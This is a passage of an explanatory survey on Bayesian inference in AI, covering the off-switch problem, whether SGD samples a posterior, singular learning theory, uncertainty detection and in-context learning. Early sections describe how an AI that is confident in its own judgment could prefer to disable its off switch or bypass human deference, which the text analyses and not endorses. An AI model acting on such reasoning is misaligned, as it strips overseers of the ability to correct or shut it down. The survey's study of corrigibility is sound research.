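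Most research on inferring preferences assumes that people choose optimally, or that they choose randomly in one of two standard ways. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* treats all of these models as misspecified, because the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex. The example of the coin with two wrong biases therefore fairly represents the normal situation.

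### Fully updated deference

Researchers at MIRI have a more general objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision, and that reason disappears once it has learned all it can.

In the example with payoffs of +10 and −20, suppose that long observation lowers the probability of −20 from 0.4 to 0.001. Acting is now worth 9.97, and deferring to an infallible person is worth 9.99. If the person is wrong more than about once in 500 decisions, the machine does better by bypassing them.

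*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and concludes that it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is still unsure what that colour is, so it would let people correct it about the colour, but not about whether to make paperclips.

The problem can appear before the machine has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information may prefer to disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. In the example, deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time has an expected value of 4.6. A machine that expected to be wrong 5% of the time after consulting its other sources would value deciding for itself at 5.3.

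Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that this is a problem only if the prior excludes the person's real preferences. If the prior includes them and the machine learns well, then a fully informed machine that refuses to shut down is right that shutting down would be bad for people. This reply is logically sound, but it gives up the proposal's most attractive feature, because people want an off switch in case they have made a mistake, possibly in the prior. Giving some probability to every computable set of preferences wouldn't be enough, since the machine also needs a likelihood, meaning a model of how people with given preferences behave, and in the procrastination example the likelihood was wrong.

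A more modest defence is that reward uncertainty could work for a while. If psychologists improve their models of human behaviour about as fast as AI systems become more capable, the machine's best guess might always be good enough for the decisions people give it. That seems possible, but it is a forecast about two fields of research.

Uncertainty that a machine can never resolve doesn't guarantee that it will remain deferential. Once it expects no further useful evidence, it can average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a case where learning stops short of certainty. Someone who makes coffee may want only coffee, or may be equally happy with tea. If the two are equally likely at first, and a person who likes both makes coffee half the time, then seeing one cup of coffee raises the probability of "only coffee" to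 2/3, however reliably people act on their preferences. In the paper's solution, the person chooses actions partly to teach the machine, and the machine interprets them with that in mind.

### Larger games and other routes to shutdown

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps people in the video game Minecraft while considering more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. This weakens the objection that assistance games are too hard to compute, but even a set that large can omit the right goal.

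Other recent work tries to make machines accept shutdown without relying on their uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. Its method alters any given goal so that the AI has no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task.

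*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine several objectives in strict order of priority. Keeping the off switch accessible and communicating truthfully both rank above the task, so no amount of confidence about the task can justify disabling the switch. The paper also proves that accepting correction and being beneficial overall are logically independent, meaning neither implies the other. A machine could obey every shutdown order and still do more harm than good if the people in charge of the switch don't notice the harm in time.

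## Whether training a neural network is Bayesian inference

In an assistance game, the machine updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule by assumption. Engineers train real AI systems with SGD, which has no step that lists hypotheses or averages over them. Some researchers nevertheless argue that SGD behaves much like Bayesian inference. If they are right, we could learn what training tends to produce by studying networks with random weights. Some arguments about how often training would produce a deceptive AI assume this.

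### One draw from the posterior

Many different weight settings make a network compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so doubling the weights going into it and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's outputs the same. The claim about SGD is therefore best stated in terms of functions.

Draw a network's weights at random, as engineers do before training, and let $P(f)$ be the probability that the network computes the function $f$. This is a prior over functions. If the training data $D$ contain no noise, a function's likelihood is 1 if it gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. For every $f$ that fits the data, the posterior is then

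$$P_{\text{B}}(f \mid D) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } D} P(g)}$$

In principle, one could sample from this posterior by drawing random networks until one made no mistakes on the training data. The claim is that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at each function with about the same probability:

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid D) \approx P_{\text{B}}(f \mid D)$$

Even if this were exact, a trained network would be a single draw from the posterior, whereas a Bayesian forecaster averages over the whole posterior. After eight heads in ten tosses, someone who picks one bias at random from the posterior curve and forecasts with it has an expected log loss of 0.606 nats on the next toss, compared with 0.562 for someone who averages over the curve. So the claim is about which networks training produces, and does not settle whether any of them does inference internally.

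### A million small networks

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) measured both probabilities. In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd from 10,000 training images. The researchers identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They trained a million networks, stopped each one as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each function came up.

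Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so they based the posterior on a Gaussian process, the distribution of functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. They drew a million functions from this posterior.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. For these common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function had a posterior probability of only $10^{-30}$. The SGD networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, compared with 1.61% for the posterior draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar, sometimes looser, agreement for other versions of SGD, for convolutional networks classifying pictures of clothes,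 and for a recurrent network classifying film reviews.

Their explanation starts with the prior. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, and a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as in Solomonoff's prior. If one function takes up $10^{20}$ times as much of the weight space as another, SGD, even if it is a poor sampler, will probably find the larger one first.

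This reasoning requires differences in volume large enough to outweigh everything else, so the agreement should fail when the differences are too small. Mingard and colleagues assigned random labels to 20% of the training images, which forces the networks towards more complicated functions and makes the differences in volume smaller. SGD's average error was then 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found had 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of SGD runs ended at one of them. This failure is serious because real datasets often contain wrong labels.

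The optimiser's settings matter too. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, raising the batch size (the number of examples used in each step) from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain this change. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They argue that the posterior explains why networks generalise at all, while the optimiser explains smaller differences in how well they do so.

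That is a reasonable division for explaining why a network gets 2% of its answers wrong rather than 50%. It is less reassuring for safety, because two networks with the same test score can behave very differently in a rare situation. The experiment also can't measure how often SGD produces functions that appear in fewer than about one in a million runs.

Another weakness is that Mingard's team used a Gaussian process to approximate the posterior. *Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) explains that in the standard infinite-width limit, a network's internal features don't depend on the data. Going beyond that limit, the paper shows that wide networks' posteriors can adapt these features to the data. Language models rely heavily on learned features, but Mingard's team compared SGD with a posterior that has none, on tasks easy enough for this to make little difference.

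### Random guessing against gradient descent

If a dataset is small enough, researchers can draw random networks until one fits it. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, did this with at most 32 training examples and two classes. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) generalised better than the random ones. Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but not of random guessing, so SGD must contribute a bias of its own. Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with larger datasets, using a method from molecular simulation. In many of their cases, typical random networks with low training loss did as well as networks trained with SGD, or better.

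Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the dataset explained the conflict. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 and explored the possible weight settings with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a technique from statistical physics. The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings and increasingly avoids accuracy levels it has already visited. Once it spends equal time at every level, the strength of the avoidance at each level shows how many weight settings have that accuracy, though one run took 645 hours.

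The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" means the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly.

| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, SGD | Clothes, random | Clothes, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

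SGD's lead shrinks a lot between 30 and 300 examples. After that the pattern is less clear, and on images of clothes the lead grows slightly. On images of digits, plain gradient descent, which uses all the data in every step, reached 88.5% with 600 examples, so the advantage over random networks doesn't come from the randomness in SGD. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more, and the optimiser less, as data accumulate. The trend supports them, but 600 images is far less data than the trillions of words used to train a language model.

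For language models, the evidence is indirect. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that random weights would give nearly the same predictions as the trained model about once in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ attempts. This probability, or volume, shrank during training. In image classifiers, a network trained to generalise badly had a smaller volume than a normally trained one. These results fit the idea that larger volumes go with simpler functions, but they don't measure how often SGD ends up in each region of weight space.

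Scherlis and Belrose themselves think it is "likely false" that real training samples from the posterior. In their example, the loss is shaped like a bowl. Suppose the bowl curves four times as sharply in one direction as in the other. With plenty of data, the posterior is twice as wide in the flatter direction. Gradient descent shrinks the initial spread by a factor of $e^{-t}$ in the flatter direction and $e^{-4t}$ in the steeper one, so at $t=3$ the spread is about 8,000 times as wide in the flatter direction, compared with twice as wide for the posterior.

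They endorse a weaker claim about basins, where a basin is the whole region of weights from which training leads to the same low-loss area. On this view, the probability that training ends in a basin equals that basin's share of the initial distribution, even though training doesn't sample correctly within the basin. For gradient descent without noise, this is true almost by definition, because a network ends in the basin where it started. The claim becomes informative if large basins also contain large volumes of good solutions, as Mingard's explanation requires. Scherlis and Belrose suggest testing this by measuring the set of starting points that lead to a given behaviour after training.

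### Noise that almost samples the posterior

There is a way to make gradient descent sample from the posterior. Let $U(w)$ be minus the log of the posterior density, and add random noise to each downhill step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \epsilon\,\nabla U(w_t) + \sqrt{2\epsilon T}\;z_t$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $z_t$ is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, and $T$ is a temperature. With small steps and enough time, the distribution of $w$ approaches one proportional to $e^{-U(w)/T}$, which at $T = 1$ is the posterior. Physicists call this process Langevin dynamics.

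SGD's steps are also noisy, because each uses a random batch of data. In 2017 Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei used this resemblance to treat SGD as approximate Bayesian inference, and Samuel Smith and Quoc Le described SGD with a similar equation. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the approximation requires small steps, batches that are a tiny part of the dataset, and noise that varies slowly across the weight space. For a fixed dataset, the temperature is then proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. This fits one of Mingard's results, in which quadrupling the step size at a batch size of 512 brought the error down to 2.14%, close to the 2.20% at a batch size of 128 with the original step size.

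But SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so SGD doesn't generally converge to the posterior, even in the long run. Training may also end before it reaches its long-run behavior. Scherlis and Belrose note that even exact Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to sample a deep network's posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) adds that the order of two limits matters. If we remove the noise and then train for a long time, the network can get stuck somewhere it would have left if we had removed the noise only after the long training.

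Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a sharper difference in a very small network that predicts $y$ as $uwx$. Only the product $uw$ affects the prediction, so $u=1, w=1$ computes the same function as $u=10, w=0.1$. Gradient descent without noise keeps $u^2-w^2$ constant. Langevin noise makes the weights wander ever further along the curve of equivalent settings. SGD does neither:

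$$\frac{d}{dt}\,|u^2-w^2| = -r\,C\,|u^2-w^2|$$

Here $r$ is the step size divided by the batch size, and $C$ measures how much the gradient varies between examples. As long as there is noise, the difference shrinks to zero, and SGD ends up on the lines where $u$ and $w$ have equal size. The posterior is spread over the whole plane, so those lines have zero probability under it, and the KL divergence between SGD's distribution and the posterior is infinite.

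This rules out treating SGD's weights as samples from the posterior over weights, at least in networks with this symmetry, including all ReLU networks. It doesn't refute Mingard's claim, because all weight settings with the same product compute the same function.

Ziyin and colleagues also worked out the distribution of the product of the weights, and here the disagreement does involve functions. Suppose the true relation is $y = x$ plus noise, and both $x$ and the noise have a variance of 1. When $r$ exceeds 1/3, SGD drives both weights to zero and the network learns nothing. If both weights start at exactly zero, they stay there at any step size. A posterior over functions does not depend on the step size or the starting point. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD is a good Bayesian sampler only when the step size is small. However, they have solved only this minimal kind of model, and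 engineers avoid both failures in practice.

The result of SGD also depends on the order of the training data, and developers of language models routinely rely on this. They first train on an enormous amount of general text and then on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which would have far less effect if they were mixed in at the start. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent data makes no difference to the posterior, because the rule multiplies likelihoods. A Bayesian can describe the second stage as a new inference with the first network as its prior, but any sequence of training stages fits that description, so it doesn't predict much.

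### Free energy and the stages of learning

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, studies the posterior of models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Classical statistics assumes that changing any parameter changes the function, which is false for neural networks.

The theory divides the weight space into regions and asks how much posterior probability each contains. A region's free energy is minus the log of its total prior times likelihood, so lower free energy means more probability. With $n$ training examples, the leading terms, which Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, uses for small networks, are

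$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

$L$ is the average log loss at the best weights in the region. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely the weights must be set. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from the best weights, $\lambda = d/2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. If a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its loss depends only on their sum, as in $(u+v)^2$, the good weights form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Then $\lambda = 1/2$, so the model has one effective parameter.

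Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 nats and $\lambda = 10$, while a more complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and $\lambda = 50$.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complicated |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,361 |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,576 |

The simple solution is at first more probable by a factor of about $e^{268}$. The two are equally probable at around 42,600 examples, and just beyond that point each extra 1% of data multiplies the odds in favour of the complicated solution by nearly 50. The theory therefore predicts sudden switches to solutions that fit better and are more complex. If two solutions fit equally well, the posterior favours the one with the smaller $\lambda$, a preference that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

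This theory describes how a posterior changes as it gains data. A network being trained changes as it takes more steps, often on the same data, and nobody has proved that the two processes go through the same stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but calls its link to SGD a conjecture.

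Language models seem to learn in stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five for one small model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, and then developed two types of attention head that together let it continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. Researchers have not worked out what mainly changes in the fifth stage. The order fits the theory, but it also fits almost any account in which networks learn easy things first.

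Lakkapragada tried a more demanding test on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. The hypothesis, borrowed from chemistry, was that the switch would happen exponentially sooner the larger the drop in free energy. Of 500 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked, and their timing followed the predicted trend only weakly. In a second experiment with 60 toy networks, even the direction of the trend depended on the method for detecting a switch. The test may also have used the wrong quantity, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the free-energy barrier between two states, and Lakkapragada used only the difference in free energy between the states.

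*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports the most detailed test on a language model. The researchers examined Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, at 154 points during its training. They intervened on the model's 144 components to find which ones it uses to match brackets, then tested whether a component becomes more tightly constrained as it becomes more important to the task. Changes in a curvature-based measure of constraint had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in importance, but most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. A measure closer to $\lambda$ was more specific to individual components, but did not track the growth of bracket-matching components that had already formed.

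Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating $\lambda$, which samples weights near the trained ones. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight in this model by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the settings were strict enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only the prior. Earlier estimates for models of this size may therefore not have measured local geometry as intended.

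### Computing a posterior deliberately

If SGD is at best a rough sampler of the posterior, engineers can try to approximate the posterior themselves. They want to average the network's predictions over all weight settings, weighted by posterior probability, but they can't compute this average exactly for any sizeable network.

The Laplace approximation trains a network as usual, then centres a bell curve on the final weights, whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves there. For the coin with eight heads in ten tosses, it gives a curve centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.126, close to the true 0.12. The curve also puts about 6% of its probability on biases above 1, which are impossible. A full Laplace approximation for a billion weights needs a matrix with $10^{18}$ entries, so in practice people keep only a simplified part of it.

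Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions and search it for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The family usually gives each weight an independent normal distribution. This roughly doubles the number of parameters, which is manageable, but ignores correlations between weights. If two weights have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of −0.99, the best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation of only 0.14, which greatly understates the uncertainty about each weight.

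Monte Carlo methods draw many weight settings from the posterior and average their predictions. Standard versions use the whole dataset at every step. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the common alternative of running Langevin dynamics on small batches. Even with small batches, the shape of the posterior makes it very hard to explore fully, and *From Global to Local* (2025) argues for sampling only around one trained network. It tests such local samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters.

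Ensembles are the simplest approach. An engineer trains, say, five networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. If Mingard and colleagues are right, each network is roughly a draw from the posterior, so the average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the posterior prediction from five samples. Training and prediction each take five times as much computation as with a single network.

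More careful sampling may add little to an ensemble. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested two Monte Carlo samplers on 30 datasets, starting each from the members of an ensemble. One sampler improved the ensemble's predictive score by 0.07% to 0.42% on average, depending on the size of the networks and the amount of data. The other sampler's effect ranged from a gain of 0.12% to a loss of 1.12%.

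### Cold posteriors

In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that sampling from neural networks' posteriors by Monte Carlo gave worse predictions than ordinary SGD. Predictions improved when they lowered the temperature $T$ below 1, which concentrates the posterior on the weights that fit best. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect.

*Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (Hanin and Jiang, 2026) uses a common version in which the temperature applies only to the likelihood, raising it to the power $1/T$. Cold posteriors need a power above 1, whereas Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for misspecification was a power below 1. For the coin, $T = 1/2$ has the same effect as the clerk's double entries.

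One possible reason is that people clean their datasets. Suppose three annotators label each picture and the dataset includes only pictures on which they agree. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the chance that three independent annotators would all choose it is $0.8^3$, or 0.51. The dataset records the three matching labels as one, so the right power is 3. Other possible reasons are the bell-curve prior on weights, which engineers choose for convenience, and training on flipped and cropped copies of each picture, which makes it unclear how many independent examples there are.

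Under each of these explanations, the problem is in the prior or the likelihood, not in Bayes' rule. It still matters in practice, because engineers who choose the temperature that predicts best on familiar data get a narrower posterior, which may leave too little uncertainty about unfamiliar data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A posterior over weights is attractive for safety mainly because it might reveal when a network is given an input that its training didn't prepare it for. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs still has to divide its probability between "cat" and "dog" when given a picture of a giraffe, and it may put nearly all of it on one label. If many weight settings fit the training data equally well but disagree about the giraffe, that disagreement is a sign that the classifier's prediction may be unreliable.

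Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark have built a posterior based on this idea. Their method finds the directions in which the weights can move without changing the network's predictions on the training data, and varies the weights randomly in those directions only. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and was trained only on inputs with $x_2 = 0$. The data determine $w_1$ but not $w_2$. If $w_2$ has a variance of 1, the variance of the prediction is 0 for the input $(1, 0)$, 0.64 for $(0.6, 0.8)$ and 1 for $(0, 1)$.

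Real networks aren't linear, so the method uses a linear approximation around the trained weights. It never stores the full matrix of weight directions, which makes it practical for large networks. Given a similar amount of memory, it was better calibrated than several established methods and achieved state-of-the-art results in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The same research explains why the ordinary Laplace approximation often fits badly. In the network that predicts $uwx$, the settings equivalent to $u = w = 1$ lie on a curve, but the approximation's bell-shaped distribution spreads out in straight lines. Starting from $u = w = 1$, raising $u$ and lowering $w$ by 0.1 gives a product of 0.99, which is nearly right, but changing each by 1 gives a product of zero. The approximation therefore assigns probability to weight settings that don't fit the training data at all.

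These methods can detect only disagreements that the network's architecture can express. If every weight setting that fits the training data treats a new input in the same wrong way, the variance is zero and the methods give no warning. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Young found that disagreement between separately trained networks can vanish while the real uncertainty remains.

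Hobbhahn chose Bayesian machine learning partly in the hope that it would help with the central problems of AI alignment. After more than two years in the field, Hobbhahn thought that probably fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should work on it. Bayesian networks were usually better than ordinary ones at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but not nearly good enough, and the methods were years behind the state of the art because they required so much computation. Hobbhahn also expected advanced AI to consist of many modules. Even if each module were Bayesian with respect to its own loss, that would guarantee nothing about the whole system.

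The Danish work weakens Hobbhahn's objection about how much computation Bayesian methods need. It doesn't affect the other main objection, that the biggest risks come from AI systems that deceive people or learn the wrong goals in training. A system can do either even on familiar inputs, and Hobbhahn thought interpretability research, which examines what goes on inside a network, was better suited to detecting this. Hobbhahn still thought Bayesian methods were worth some investment as a hedge in case deep learning stopped improving with scale.

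## Whether language models update like Bayesians

A language model could do Bayesian inference every time it reads a prompt, even if the SGD that trained it has nothing to do with Bayes' rule. If training is inference, the unknown is the right setting of the weights, and the evidence is the training data. When a trained model reads a prompt, its weights stay fixed, and the unknown is whatever produced the text, such as the bias of a coin or the intentions of a writer. Researchers became interested in inference from prompts because of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

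### How a network can learn Laplace's formula

Suppose engineers train a network to predict coin tosses. For each training sequence, they pick a new bias at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and never show it to the network. On average, one sequence in 495 starts with any particular ordering of eight heads and two tails, and one in 660 starts with that ordering followed by another head. So after those ten tosses, the next one is heads in 495/660 of cases, or 0.75. Only the true conditional distribution minimises expected log loss, so a network that reaches the minimum must give heads a probability of 0.75.

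The same reasoning works for any sequence. Averaged over all biases, a particular sequence with $h$ heads in $n$ tosses has probability $h!\,(n-h)!/(n+1)!$, and therefore

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{(h+1)!\,(n-h)!\,/\,(n+2)!}{h!\,(n-h)!\,/\,(n+1)!} = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's formula again, although no step of the training applied Bayes' rule. Any other method of finding the weights would produce the same forecasts if it got the loss low enough. The prior comes from the training data. If half the training coins had a bias of 0.4 and half had a bias of 0.7, the network would learn to predict 0.69 after the same ten tosses. It would do as badly on a fair coin as the learner with two wrong hypotheses.

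Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove more generally that when the tasks in a family differ in some hidden quantity, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss averages its predictions over the posterior for that quantity. They stress that this posterior is not over the network's weights.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real network learns to predict like a Bayesian, and the incentive to do so can be weak. After eight heads in ten tosses, predicting the raw frequency of 0.8 instead of the Bayesian 0.75 raises expected loss by 0.007 nats. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, using the raw frequency raises it by about a millionth of a nat.

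Right answers also don't show that a network contains anything like a set of hypotheses. Researchers therefore compare a model's predictions with the Bayesian ones, look for a posterior in its internal activity, and check whether the probabilities it states are consistent with each other. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Predictions

In 2021 Xie and colleagues gave an early theoretical account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They modelled text with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a symbol from each. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), their result is that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of such processes can learn in context by implicit Bayesian inference, provided the processes are regular and distinguishable enough. Experiments on synthetic text supported this, but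 the theorem doesn't cover ordinary prompts in natural language.

Agarwal's team tested small networks on tasks where the exact posterior is known. In one task, each sequence pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs in a new random order, and the network predicts the output paired with the next input. The training data included only 100,000 of the roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible pairings, so memorising them wouldn't help. A Bayesian spreads its probability evenly over the outputs that haven't appeared yet. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 2.7 million weights came within 0.0008 nats of this distribution in KL divergence.

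A network can solve that task just by crossing off outputs already used. A harder task required following a hidden Markov model whose rules changed with every sequence, and a similar transformer came within 0.0001 nats. Performance depended heavily on architecture. When the task was to look up one of 16 pairs from earlier in the sequence, the transformer was always right, while an LSTM, an older design, did no better than chance.

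*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), the third paper in the series, tests models trained on ordinary text. Each prompt contained up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. The researchers compared the entropy of each model's forecast with that of a Bayesian who started from a uniform prior and expected some labels to be wrong. The average difference was 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.44 bits for the much smaller Pythia-410M. Those are large errors, given that a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. But nobody trained these models on that task, so there is no particular reason to expect their forecasts to reflect the researchers' prior.

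One way around the problem is to check a model's probabilities against each other. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities a model assigned to a speaker's favourite author being Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for "social observers". It also measured the probability the model assigned to that remark coming from an admirer of each author. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log odds between the two authors should equal the log of the ratio between the two probabilities of the remark.

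Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion weights, and it was generally higher for larger models. All the models updated too little. Even the Qwen model changed its log odds by less than half as much as its own likelihoods implied. This looks like the slowed updating that Grünwald and van Ommen recommended, but it may be partly an artefact. The shortfall was larger when the remark was less probable, and noise in the measured likelihoods would also make the updates look too small.

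### Tosses that the model makes up

A Bayesian who expects a coin's tosses to be interchangeable can't change their forecast, on average, by imagining more tosses. After eight heads in ten, Laplace's formula gives 0.75. Another head would raise the forecast to 10/13, and a tail would lower it to 9/13. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to

$$0.75 \times \tfrac{10}{13} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{9}{13} = 0.75$$

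A Bayesian's forecasts should not drift on average as it generates more data from them. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If a model's forecasts do drift on average, the model has learned something from data it made up. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this by giving models 50 coin tosses and letting them generate more. With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 often didn't. Failures were more common with 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a text version about patients with symptoms and diseases.

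Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The long runs are weaker evidence for this than they look, because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each toss has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 tosses, so the researchers relied mainly on short runs.

The test also assumes that the model treats the tosses as interchangeable. Someone who suspects that a machine is alternating heads and tails should make different forecasts for the next toss and the one after it, and the internet text used to train language models contains many lists in which order matters. So the failures rule out the simple Bayesian model that a statistician would use for coins, but a Bayesian with a prior that allows order to matter could fail in the same way. That possibility wouldn't help someone who wanted to use the language model to simulate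 the remaining patients in a clinical trial, one of the uses that Falck and colleagues had in mind.

### Looking for the posterior inside

If a process has three hidden states, an observer's beliefs about the current state correspond to a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. The point moves as evidence arrives, and for some processes the points it can reach form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports finding this fractal in a small transformer trained only to predict the next symbol. The fractal appeared in a linear projection of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

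Real text has no known set of hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026) added one in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and at each token the current direction had a 5% chance of changing to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-weight transformer on the text.

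An ideal observer who knew the whole procedure could identify the current direction 76% of the time. A linear readout from the new transformer was correct 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. However, a readout from a control model reached 52% on the same documents, even though that model was trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere and so could not have learned the ring. Most of the readout's accuracy therefore came from recognizing the current style of text, and only a small part came from information about how the hidden state moves.

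The evidence from larger models is more limited. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the corners of a triangle or pyramid. In five of 13 candidate groups, the position between the corners predicted the next token better than any single feature, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one group also gave promising results when Levinson used it to steer the model's output, and it seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved arrangements of posteriors in models without fine-tuning, but only for numerical data.

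Finding a posterior in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Geometric Scaling*, Agarwal and colleagues found a direction in Pythia-410M's activity that tracked the model's uncertainty, and removed it at five layers. The correlation between that direction and the uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the match between the model's forecasts and the Bayesian ones changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions slightly improved the match. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects the inference, but that other parts of the network carry it out.

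Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, got better results with a model trained for the purpose. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a user and was then shown which one the user preferred. One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the users' true choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to chance.

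The Bayesian-trained version also encoded the assistant's beliefs more accurately, and altering those beliefs changed its recommendations somewhat. Copying them into the other version moved its recommendations part of the way toward the assistant's. The argument from the coins implies that a network trained on enough true choices should learn to make Bayesian forecasts of what users will choose. The 69% suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can stop well short of that limit.

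### Stated probabilities

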